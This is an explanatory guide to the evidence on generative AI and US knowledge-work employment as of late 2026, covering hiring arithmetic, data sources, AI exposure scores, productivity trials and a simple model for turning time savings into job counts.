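# Generative AI, hiring and job numbers in knowledge work: how to judge the evidence and make a forecast

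## What is being asked, and how jobs are counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. It now includes agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Much of what generative AI produces is also the usual output of knowledge work, meaning jobs that mainly produce information, judgement or documents, such as those in software, marketing, law and finance. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and employers have been asking whether generative AI changes how many people work in these jobs, and how well anyone can forecast the effect.

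As of December 2026, no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI is visible in the United States. Hiring of early-career workers is weaker in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that weakness AI has caused. Exposure here means the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or speed up, not a prediction of job loss. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP and reports a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper describes this pattern without settling its cause.

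The 19% is a kept-pace gap, which is how far a group's employment lies below where it would be if it had grown as fast as a comparison group's. The actual fall in employment was smaller. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of early-career workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. For every 100 workers at the start, the exposed group had 89 at the end and the less exposed group had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

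### Four different questions

People who ask whether AI is taking jobs may mean the total number of jobs, the number in one occupation, the rate of hiring, or the tasks and skills that make up the work. The answer may be different for each.

The total number of jobs is the easiest count to look up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of job counts, reported in *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* that US payrolls grew by 885,000 over the year. Sellers (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, reported that the bureau has since cut its September and October figures by a combined 78,000, which leaves a gain of about 807,000, or half a percent. But a total can hide a large loss among a small group of workers. In the ADP sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026),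 early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022. Even if all of them worked in highly exposed occupations and AI caused the whole 19% gap, the missing jobs would come to only about one and a half for every hundred in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

Jobs in one occupation are harder to follow, because the monthly payroll count is broken down by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each workplace by its principal activity, so a bank's programmers count towards finance. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the bureau's monthly release for October, reports that professional and business services had gained 269,000 jobs since a low point a year earlier. That category includes law firms and advertising agencies, but also temp agencies and waste collection, so the gain is weak evidence about lawyers or copywriters.

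Hiring is a flow, and it can fall for years while the number of people at work barely moves. The arithmetic comes below.

The mix of tasks can change while all the other numbers stay the same. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup survey report, found that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing than before, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. AI is a substitute when it does a task in place of the worker, and a complement when it makes the worker more valuable. It may well be both within one job, depending on the task.

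A forecaster first has to choose between these questions. A request to predict "the effect of AI on legal jobs" can't be answered until someone specifies the group of workers, the place, the date and the published data series that will be used to check the prediction. It also matters whether the client wants a forecast, which is what the forecaster expects to happen, or a projection, which is what would happen under stated assumptions.

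### Hires, separations and headcount

Headcount is the number of people employed at a given moment. Hires are the people who join an employer in a period, and separations are the people who leave it, whether by choice or not. The three fit together exactly:

change in headcount = hires − separations

An employer of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year to resignation, retirement and dismissal must hire 100 a year to keep its headcount steady. If it decides to shrink to 950 within a year, and 100 people still leave, it hires only 50. Headcount falls by 5% and hiring by half, with no extra layoffs.

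The change also appears sooner in hires than in headcount. At 100 hires a year the employer takes on about eight people a month, and after the decision it takes on about four. That drop is visible in the first month, when headcount has fallen only from 1,000 to 996, a change small enough to miss.

A cut in headcount shows up most clearly in hiring at employers that few people leave. As a share of headcount, hires equal the separation rate plus the growth rate, so a 5% cut halves hiring only where 10% of staff leave each year. Turnover across the whole economy is much higher. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October 2026. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) gives a hires rate of 3.4%, which implies about 159 million payroll jobs and a separation rate near 3.3%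 a month, or roughly 39% a year. With that much turnover, an employer of 1,000 hires 390 people a year to keep its headcount steady and 340 to shrink by 5%, which is 13% fewer.

Weak hiring is also hard to interpret without data on separations, because under the identity hiring can fall even when employers want as many staff as before. If separations at the first employer drop from 100 to 80 because people are nervous about changing jobs, it needs only 80 hires to keep its headcount steady, a fifth fewer than before. Something like this may be happening nationally. Irwin gives a layoff rate of 1%, near historic lows, and a quits rate that slipped to 2.1% in October.

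Slower hiring also affects age groups unequally. Suppose the employer of 1,000 has 80 workers aged 22 to 25, twenty of each age, and none of them quits. Each year it recruits twenty 22-year-olds, while twenty workers turn 26 and leave the group. If it starts recruiting only ten a year and changes nothing else, the group shrinks to 70 after one year and 40 after four. In the first year, total headcount falls by 1% and the early-career group by 12.5%, with no dismissals. This is consistent with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the payroll records, where the gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young workers. Any cause of reduced hiring would produce the same pattern.

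### Where the numbers come from

No single record covers age, occupation, hiring and the whole economy at once, and the quick ones tend to be the patchy ones.

| Record | Covers | Leaves out | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official employer survey | Jobs, hours and pay by industry, from about 119,000 employers | Age, occupation, farm work, unincorporated self-employed people | About three weeks, then revisions |
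| Official household survey | Employment and unemployment by age, education and occupation, from about 60,000 households | Reliable detail on small groups | About three weeks |
| Official openings and turnover survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs by industry | Age and occupation | About a month |
| State unemployment-insurance tax records | Almost all payroll jobs, by quarter | Occupation, in most states; self-employed people | Several months |
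| Private payroll records | Pay, age and detailed occupation, month by month | Employers that use another payroll company | Weeks |
| Job adverts | Duties and skills that employers ask for | Whether anyone got the job; posts filled without an advert | Days |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs two monthly surveys. The employer survey counts a person with two jobs twice, while the household survey counts them once. A copywriter who loses a staff job and goes freelance drops out of the employer survey but still counts as employed in the household survey. The employer survey measures the total far more precisely because its sample covers about 26% of all payroll jobs. The Bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs in the employer survey or about 650,000 people in the household survey. Household survey estimates for a small group, such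 as 22-to-25-year-olds in one occupation, are even less precise because they rest on very few interviews. The household survey also has no data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped collection.

The bureau revises each month's payroll estimate twice as late replies come in. Its estimate for September 2026 began as a gain of 29,000, rose to 60,000 in the November release and fell to 3,000 in the December one. Once a year, the bureau also adjusts the whole series to tax records, which are nearly complete because employers must file them. This adjustment comes late, and the payroll figures published in November 2026 were still tied to tax records for March 2025. Between adjustments, the bureau uses a model to estimate jobs at new businesses, because it adds new firms to its sample only twice a year. If AI is helping people start small companies or closing old ones, the official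 count would be slowest to pick up those changes.

State tax records are the best check on other job data. Each filing lists the employer, the worker and the pay, but usually not the worker's occupation, so studies that use these records have to measure exposure to AI by industry.

Private payroll records fill that gap. ADP processes pay for about one in six US workers, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses its records to track more than 730 occupations month by month and by age. To keep changes in ADP's client list from looking like changes in employment, the researchers include only firms with five unbroken years in the data, about 25,000 of them, with 4.6 million workers in November 2022. This excludes firms that have closed and any start-up founded in 2024, however many graduates it has hired. The lab warns that the sample represents neither the US labour market nor ADP's own clients,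 and offers it as an early signal to use alongside the slower, representative data.

Job adverts are the fastest record and the only one in the table that describes the content of the work, so they suit the question about tasks and skills. They are a poor guide to job numbers, because one advert may lead to ten hires or to none, and some stay up long after the employer has stopped looking. The official survey of employers' openings has a similar weakness. Openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, and Irwin pointed out that the rise was led by finance and insurance (up 162,000) and professional and business services (up 108,000), white-collar fields that look vulnerable to AI. That is some evidence against a collapse in demand for knowledge workers. But the rate of hiring did not change that month, and the bureau described total openings as "little changed".

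### The figures for late 2026

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1%, and payrolls fell by 6,000. Sellers compared the payroll figure with a consensus forecast of 86,000 new jobs and quoted Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who called the report shocking. The surprise is smaller than it sounds, because a miss of 92,000 lies inside the survey's margin of error, and the bureau described payrolls as essentially unchanged. The three-month average, a weak 47,000 jobs a month, is the better number to use in a forecast.

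The fall in unemployment is a weaker sign of improvement than it would normally be. People count as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks, so those who give up looking are no longer counted. The labour force, which is everyone working or looking for work, shrank by 178,000 in November. In October it was 170.7 million, of whom 7.07 million were unemployed. If 178,000 unemployed people had stopped looking, the rate would have dropped from 4.1% to 4.0% without anyone finding a job. Gould interprets the month the same way in *A weakening labor market*, a commentary for the Economic Policy Institute, and notes that the share of the population in work did not change.

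In any case, the unemployment rate is a crude measure for the question about AI. A law graduate who works in a café counts as employed, and one who returns to university counts as outside the labour force unless they are also looking for work. The monthly release includes a separate rate for people with a bachelor's degree, 2.6% in October, but only for those aged 25 and over, which leaves out most of the early-career group.

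AI use at work is now common but still small when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. The figures come from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which is based on a nationally representative survey of people aged 18 to 64. Stricter definitions give lower numbers. In a study by Gallup and two partner organisations, 28% of employees said they use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

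The tracker's estimate of time is the more useful one for counting jobs. In May, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours, and it saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. At an employer of 1,000 people, that saving equals the working time of 22 people, but it is spread across some 450 users who each save about two hours a week.

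## Scoring how much of an occupation's work AI can do

The 19% gap in the payroll records is between "highly exposed" occupations and less exposed ones, so it depends on how researchers sorted the occupations. Most researchers start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks that make up each job. Apollo (2026), an investment firm that compared five exposure measures, puts the average at 20 to 30 tasks per occupation. Researchers rate whether AI could do each task or speed it up, then average the ratings, often giving important tasks more weight. The result is usually a score between 0 and 1. The choices researchers make at each step can change the score a lot.

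### Rating tasks one by one

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring scheme that much later work borrows. A task counts as exposed if access to a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality is the same if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

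A task is directly exposed if a general chatbot alone can halve the time needed to do it. It is exposed with added software if the chatbot alone can't do that but a tool built on the model could, such as one that searches a firm's own files. All other tasks are unexposed, including those where AI would save time but lower the quality of the work.

An occupation's score then depends on how much a task counts when it needs software that may not exist yet:

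exposure score = (direct tasks + w × tasks needing software) ÷ all tasks

A paralegal with ten equally weighted tasks might have three that are directly exposed, four that need software and three that are unexposed. The score is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, with w = 0. It is (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.5, with w = 0.5, and 0.7 with w = 1. Eloundou and colleagues treat the lowest score as a floor and the highest as a ceiling. They mostly report the middle one, because building the software takes extra investment.

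The same choice changes estimates for the whole economy. If tasks that need software get zero weight, only 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed. The middle weight gives about 19%, and full weight, which also includes image tools, gives up to 49%. All three figures come from one paper, and a writer could quote any of them as the share of workers heavily exposed to AI.

The score also depends on how much weight each task gets. O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight. The paralegal's middle score rises from 0.5 to 0.62 if the three directly exposed tasks are the core ones, and falls to 0.38 if the three unexposed tasks are.

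These numbers don't measure the share of time saved. A task counts in full if AI cuts the time it takes by at least half, so if all ten tasks took equally long, halving the time spent on the three directly exposed ones would save 15% of the paralegal's week, not 30%. Eloundou and colleagues also guessed that real savings would be smaller than their ratings implied.

The ratings are opinions, and the raters often disagreed. The raters were people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, the researchers themselves, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People and GPT-4 chose the same rating, out of three options, about 66% of the time. When GPT-4 was given a second version of the instructions, its ratings matched its earlier ones only 76% of the time. Many such errors cancel out over a whole occupation, and the average middle score was 0.30 from people and 0.34 from GPT-4.

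Errors that come from not knowing the job are less likely to cancel out. The human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier and an online shopkeeper, though only the shopkeeper does all of it at a computer. The paper also reports fairly high exposure for barbers, a result its authors call curious.

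Changing the definition of exposure can change the scores more than changing the raters. In *US Job Market Visualizer*, Karpathy asks a language model to score whole occupations from 0 to 10. Under his instructions, any job a person can do entirely from a home office scores at least 7. The instructions also count AI "making each worker so productive that fewer are needed" as exposure, which builds a prediction about jobs into the score. They list paralegals and copywriters as examples of an 8 or 9, so the model is given the scores for those occupations in advance. Karpathy describes the site as a tool for exploring data, not as serious economics. Its scores don't measure the same thing as the 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 above, so a forecast can't use them interchangeably.

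### Scores from abilities and from usage logs

O*NET also describes occupations by the abilities they require, such as reading comprehension. Before ChatGPT, the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans used these descriptions to build a different kind of score. They surveyed people online about how closely each of ten AI applications related to each ability. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to the AI applications.

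Paralegals and judges both rely on reading and reasoning, so an ability-based score will tend to rate them similarly. A task-based score can reflect that judges preside over hearings and paralegals do not. Ability-based scores are better for showing which broad kinds of work AI might eventually be able to do, but they help little in identifying which tasks an employer could hand over to AI this year.

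Other researchers look at what people already do with AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, matches records of Claude use to O*NET tasks and calls the result observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible for AI and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for that task. It counts in full when people hand it over completely and half when they work on it with Claude. To score an occupation, Anthropic averages its tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

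Suppose four of the paralegal's seven feasible tasks appear in the logs often enough to count. People hand two of them over to Claude and work with it on the other two. If all ten tasks take equally long, observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.3, compared with a middle theoretical score of 0.5.

In the real data, the gap between theoretical score and observed exposure is much wider. Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical score of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and financial analysts are also among the most exposed. About 30% of workers have an observed exposure of zero because their tasks hardly appear in the logs.

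Some of the gap between 94% and 33% may be job losses still to come, since new tools take time to spread. But Anthropic also lists model limitations, legal constraints and the need for human checking as reasons why people do not use AI for tasks that it could in theory speed up. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. The log data do support the theoretical ratings in one respect, because 97% of the tasks that people brought to Claude were already rated as feasible. This check can catch tasks wrongly rated as out of reach, but not those wrongly rated as feasible, because they would be missing from the logs.

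Microsoft's researchers built a similar measure from 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant between January and September 2024 (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Working with AI*). They sorted the conversations into broad work activities, separating what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. For example, a paralegal who wants to review a contract may get a summary or some advice on what to look for. Their score also takes into account how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it covered. Use was most common and most successful in gathering, creating and passing on information. The scores have a correlation of 0.73 with an earlier set of predicted scores, so either set accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other. The predictions had been too low for proofreaders and software developers.

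Bing Copilot, as it was then called, was open to anyone, so its logs mix office work with private use. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies the same score to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace product. The average conversation contained 1.68 activities that the user was pursuing and 3.26 that Copilot performed. Counting Copilot's activities would therefore make AI use at work look more extensive than counting users' activities.

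### How BLS merged five measures into four categories

On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published an exposure category for each of the 831 occupations in its employment projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how BLS combined five outside sources, four of which appear above. For the fifth, Eisfeldt and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate O*NET tasks using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues.

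| Source | What it scores | Who or what did the rating | Date of the AI evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities | Online survey respondents | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | People and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Tasks that appear in Claude use | Claude | 2025 for use, 2023 for feasibility |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Broad activities that appear in Copilot use | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | Mostly 2024 |

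The five sets of scores use different scales, so BLS first converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score in the same source. It then took each occupation's median rank across the three theoretical sources and its median rank across the two usage sources. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90 has a theoretical median of 0.85. If its usage ranks are 0.70 and 0.90, its usage median is their midpoint, 0.80. A clustering algorithm, which groups items that lie close together, then used these pairs of medians to sort occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

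Because not every source covers every occupation, BLS filled 211 of the 4,155 entries in its table with estimates from the other sources and from related occupations. This affected 75 occupations. Anyone forecasting for a small or unusual occupation should check whether it is one of the 75.

The five sources are also not fully independent, because three of them share one definition of exposure. Eisfeldt and colleagues use the Eloundou rubric, and Anthropic counts only tasks that pass it. Two of the three theoretical ranks are based on that rubric, so when those two are close, the median is equal or close to them whatever the ability-based rank is.

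About a quarter of the 831 occupations (206) rank as very high in AI exposure. They include software developers, data scientists and financial managers, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). The same article describes accountants, auditors and market research analysts (the closest of these to marketing) as similar cases. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, adds web developers and personal financial advisors.

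A forecaster should look up lawyers and paralegals separately in BLS's table because their tasks differ. Representing clients in court is a lawyer's task, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work beyond AI's reach. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS lists legal services among the areas where it expects AI-related changes to be concentrated, alongside computing, media and design, and business administration.

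So the categories separate knowledge work from plumbing and cleaning, but they do little to distinguish between kinds of knowledge work. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category, while BLS projects that jobs will fall by 5% for the representatives and grow by nearly 4% for the developers. Staff at the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found a similar split in past data. Advertising sales agents and market research analysts have almost the same Microsoft score, 36% and 35%, but between 2019 and 2024 employment fell by 24.9% among the sales agents and rose by 26.9% among the analysts. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so we can't use this comparison to measure AI's effect, but it does show how much other factors affect employment.

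### Where the scores mislead

A percentile rank shows how an occupation's score compares with others, not how much of its work AI can do. If three occupations score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, their percentile ranks are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The ranks are evenly spaced, although the first two scores are nearly identical and the third is far higher. If better AI doubled all three scores, the ranks would stay the same, so categories based on them can't show whether exposure is growing. An occupation in the "very high" category ranks high compared with others, but AI may not be able to do most of the job.

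The theoretical scores are also out of date. BLS says they reflect, at best, the AI available by mid-2023. Eloundou and colleagues' raters had GPT-3.5 and related models in mind when they judged what a chatbot could do alone. AI has improved quickly since then. On SWE-Bench, a test built from software engineering problems, AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025).

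If a law firm can now buy the software that four of the paralegal's tasks needed, those tasks should count at full weight instead of half, and the score becomes 0.7. Some of the three unexposed tasks may now be exposed too.

The obvious remedy is to re-rate the tasks with newer models. Dominski and Lee (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. Both models date from 2024, so their ratings now need updating too. Newer models also won't necessarily give better ratings, since a model's ratings of its own abilities can be wrong.

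Usage logs are more recent, but they cover only one product's customers. BLS warns that they may overrepresent early adopters. Programmers adopted Claude early and in large numbers, which probably explains part of their 75%. The logs also link each conversation to a task, not a worker. If a shop owner asks Claude to draft a lease, that conversation can raise the score for lawyers even though no lawyer was involved. It may still matter for legal jobs, since the shop owner might otherwise have paid a lawyer, but it isn't evidence that lawyers use AI.

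All five sources treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks, but real tasks depend on each other. If AI halves the time a paralegal takes to draft a filing, a lawyer still has to check it, and faster drafting may only lengthen the lawyer's queue. Anthropic cites work by the economists Gans and Goldfarb, who show that in jobs where every step depends on the others, employment may respond only once AI has reached all the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs do not break down into separate tasks.

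The measures disagree most about the occupations that matter most to a forecast about knowledge work. The Budget Lab at Yale compared seven measures, and Nordqvist reports that they agreed strongly about plumbers and disagreed more about occupations with scores near the top. One sensible response is to repeat an analysis with several measures. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2025) used five in its study of AI and jobs, and gave its findings extra weight because they held across all five. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the measures don't share a rubric.

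### Tests on real professional tasks

An exposure score is someone's estimate of what AI could do. Researchers can also give AI the work and compare its results with those of professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues did this in 2025 with a predefined set of economically valuable tasks. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the study found that AI systems could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals.

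This figure and the exposure scores measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether AI would halve the time a task takes with a person still in charge, while Patwardhan and colleagues asked how good the AI's work was. A system can produce worse work than the professional and still halve the time, if the professional can quickly fix the draft. It can also match the professional's quality but save very little time, if somebody has to check every line before the work goes to a client. So the 47% can't simply replace the paralegal's 0.5, nor does it set an upper limit on that score.

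The 47% may overstate what AI could take over at the time. In a predefined task, somebody has already decided what needs doing, which is a large part of the job for a marketing manager or a lawyer with a new client. The 47% is also an "up to" figure, so a typical system would do worse. But AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so the figure is too old to use as an estimate of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

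The coding results suggest that high test scores don't quickly lead to use at work. AI systems solved 71.7% of SWE-Bench problems in 2024, yet in Anthropic's data, which run into 2025, Claude covered only a third of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. The two numbers measure different work, because those occupations include many people who are not programmers, and benchmark problems are tidier than requests from colleagues. Still, a forecast of AI use on the job based directly on the test score would have been far too early.

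For a forecast about one employer, running a small version of both tests is better than looking up a published score. The forecaster can start with the occupation's O*NET tasks, remove those that the employer's staff don't do, and add any that are missing. The next step is to give a current AI system real examples of each task, have someone who does the job judge the output without knowing its source, and time the work with and without AI. Recording the model and the date beside the score lets readers see how old it is. Some of the ratings that BLS combined in August 2026 were already three years old.

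## From time saved to the number of jobs

Exposure scores estimate how much of a job AI could speed up. To estimate the number of jobs from these scores, a forecaster has to measure how much time AI actually saves, then work out what employers and customers do with the saving.

Economists usually express time saved as a rise in productivity, which is output per hour of work. The same change has a different percentage in each measure. If AI halves the time a contract review takes, productivity doubles, a rise of 100%. A 15% rise in productivity means each unit of output takes 13% less time, because 1 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.87.

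### The customer-support rollout

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a staggered rollout, in which workers get a tool at different dates and researchers compare those who have it with those who don't. The workers were support agents, most of them in the Philippines, for a large US company that sells business software. They answer technical questions from small-business owners in text chats that last about 40 minutes. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies based on the chat, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

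Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the company had paid for a limited number of places, so agents on the same team got access to the assistant months apart. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, including 1,636 who appear after receiving the assistant. Managers chose who went first, and they seem to have favoured stronger agents. Agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain from AI was 24% after adjusting only for date and location. It fell to 15% when the researchers compared each agent with their own earlier record and allowed for the improvement that comes with experience.

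Individual chats became only 8.5% shorter. The rest of the gain came mostly from agents handling more chats at once, so a researcher who timed single chats would have underestimated the total gain. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed on average.

Less skilled and newer agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach.

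Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to show effects on total employment or pay, so the 15% can't be turned straight into a number of jobs. They had no data on how many people the company went on to hire. The assistant they studied is also six years old and far weaker than current systems.

### Two randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so managers can't pick their best people to receive it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a four-week trial that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in early 2024. From 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job, Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 to receive an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

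The assistant helped agents identify problems 7.9% faster, but it shortened chats overall by only 1.1%. One reason is that agents used a suggestion in only about 22% of chats, and 18% of the agents with access never used one. The researchers estimate that chats would be 4.1% shorter if agents went from never using the suggestions to always using them. An employer considering the tool for everyone should plan on chats being 1.1% shorter, unless it has a way to get agents to use the suggestions more.

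The work itself also limited the gain. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Much of the rest can be spent contacting sellers or waiting for approval. Even if AI had identified the problem instantly and nothing else had changed, chats would have been less than 8% shorter.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings when agents used the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, and suspect that it disrupted how they handled several customers at once.

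A trial like this can't show what happens to hiring. Alibaba gave the assistant to all agents the day after the trial ended, so there was no longer a comparison group. It did the same after a second trial that August, in which 302 workers supervised an AI agent that answered customers itself (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026).

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ordinary office work among these sources. Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers and sells the product, gave its Copilot assistant to about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Users may have finished documents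 faster, but any speed-up was much smaller than an earlier laboratory trial of writing found, and they didn't produce more documents.

### Usage logs and workers' own estimates

Trials are slow and cover a few employers. Usage logs cover far more tasks, but the time savings in them are estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* used Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. It weighted tasks by length because a simple count would, for example, give each of a software developer's nine trivial updates as much weight as one critical change. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, people finished tasks of about 90 minutes roughly 80% faster.

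Nobody timed these tasks. The transcripts also can't show how long users spent afterwards checking, fixing or discarding the results, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Anthropic (2026) has since added estimates of whether Claude succeeded, but Claude made those estimates too.

The GenAI Adoption Tracker surveys workers and asks those who use AI how many extra hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without it. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which uses these answers, the saving rose from 1.4% of all US working hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, so the average user saved about 5.5% of their hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Impact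 of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reported almost the same figure, 5.4%. The total seems to have grown because more people use AI, not because each user saves more. This is surprising, given how much AI improved in between. The survey may be missing some of the change, because its top answer is "more than 4 additional hours".

The surveys and the logs are hard to reconcile. Workers say that AI assists 6.3% of their hours. If it cut the time those tasks take by 80%, one assisted hour would replace five unassisted ones, and the saving would equal about a quarter of all hours worked. The reported saving of 2.2% implies that AI cut the time by only about 26%. For forecasting a whole occupation, the survey figure is the safer starting point, since it covers everything a person does in a week and includes people who don't use AI. It is still based on each worker's guess.

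### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a memo takes two hours to write. If AI drafts it in 10 minutes and the writer needs 50 minutes to check and correct the draft, the net saving is one hour. Anyone who times only the drafting would count a saving of 110 minutes.

Checking is already part of the work AI creates. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, and about 17% had where their employer backed its use. Reviewing AI output and checking that it follows the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring students' use.

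Most of the time saved seems to go back into the job. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, instead infer from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers that users mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Users saved 3.8% of their working time, but those who saved more did not report producing more.

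The Korean inference is weaker because it rests on the lack of a correlation between two self-reported numbers, and careless answers to either question would also hide a correlation. But Danish workers may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks. Either way, the time saved had little effect on the hours that employers recorded. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the Danish answers to official records and ruled out average effects on hours or earnings larger than 2%, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their data end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

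Saved time does not reduce headcount by itself if workers spend it on other tasks or longer breaks. Jobs change when an employer sells more with the same staff or produces the same amount with fewer people.

### Turning hours into jobs

Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40% of the work in an occupation, even after counting the time spent checking its output. The other 60% takes as long as before, so each unit of output needs 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the original hours. If customers bought the same amount as before, 20 of every 100 jobs would disappear.

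But the work has also become cheaper. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of a unit, the cost falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 of what it was. If employers pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 12% and customers buy more. How much more depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. The effect on jobs is:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = hours per unit × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

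With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 6.6% more and employment falls by about 15% (0.8 × 1.066 = 0.853). With an elasticity of 2, customers buy 29% more and employment rises by about 3%. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.75, where customers buy 25% more and the extra work makes up for the hours saved.

For small time savings, the break-even elasticity is roughly 1 divided by labour's share of the cost, or 1.67 here. If labour were the only cost, the price would fall by the same percentage as the hours, and any elasticity above 1 would add jobs. If labour were only 30% of the cost, the break-even would be about 3.3, because saving labour would lower the price much less.

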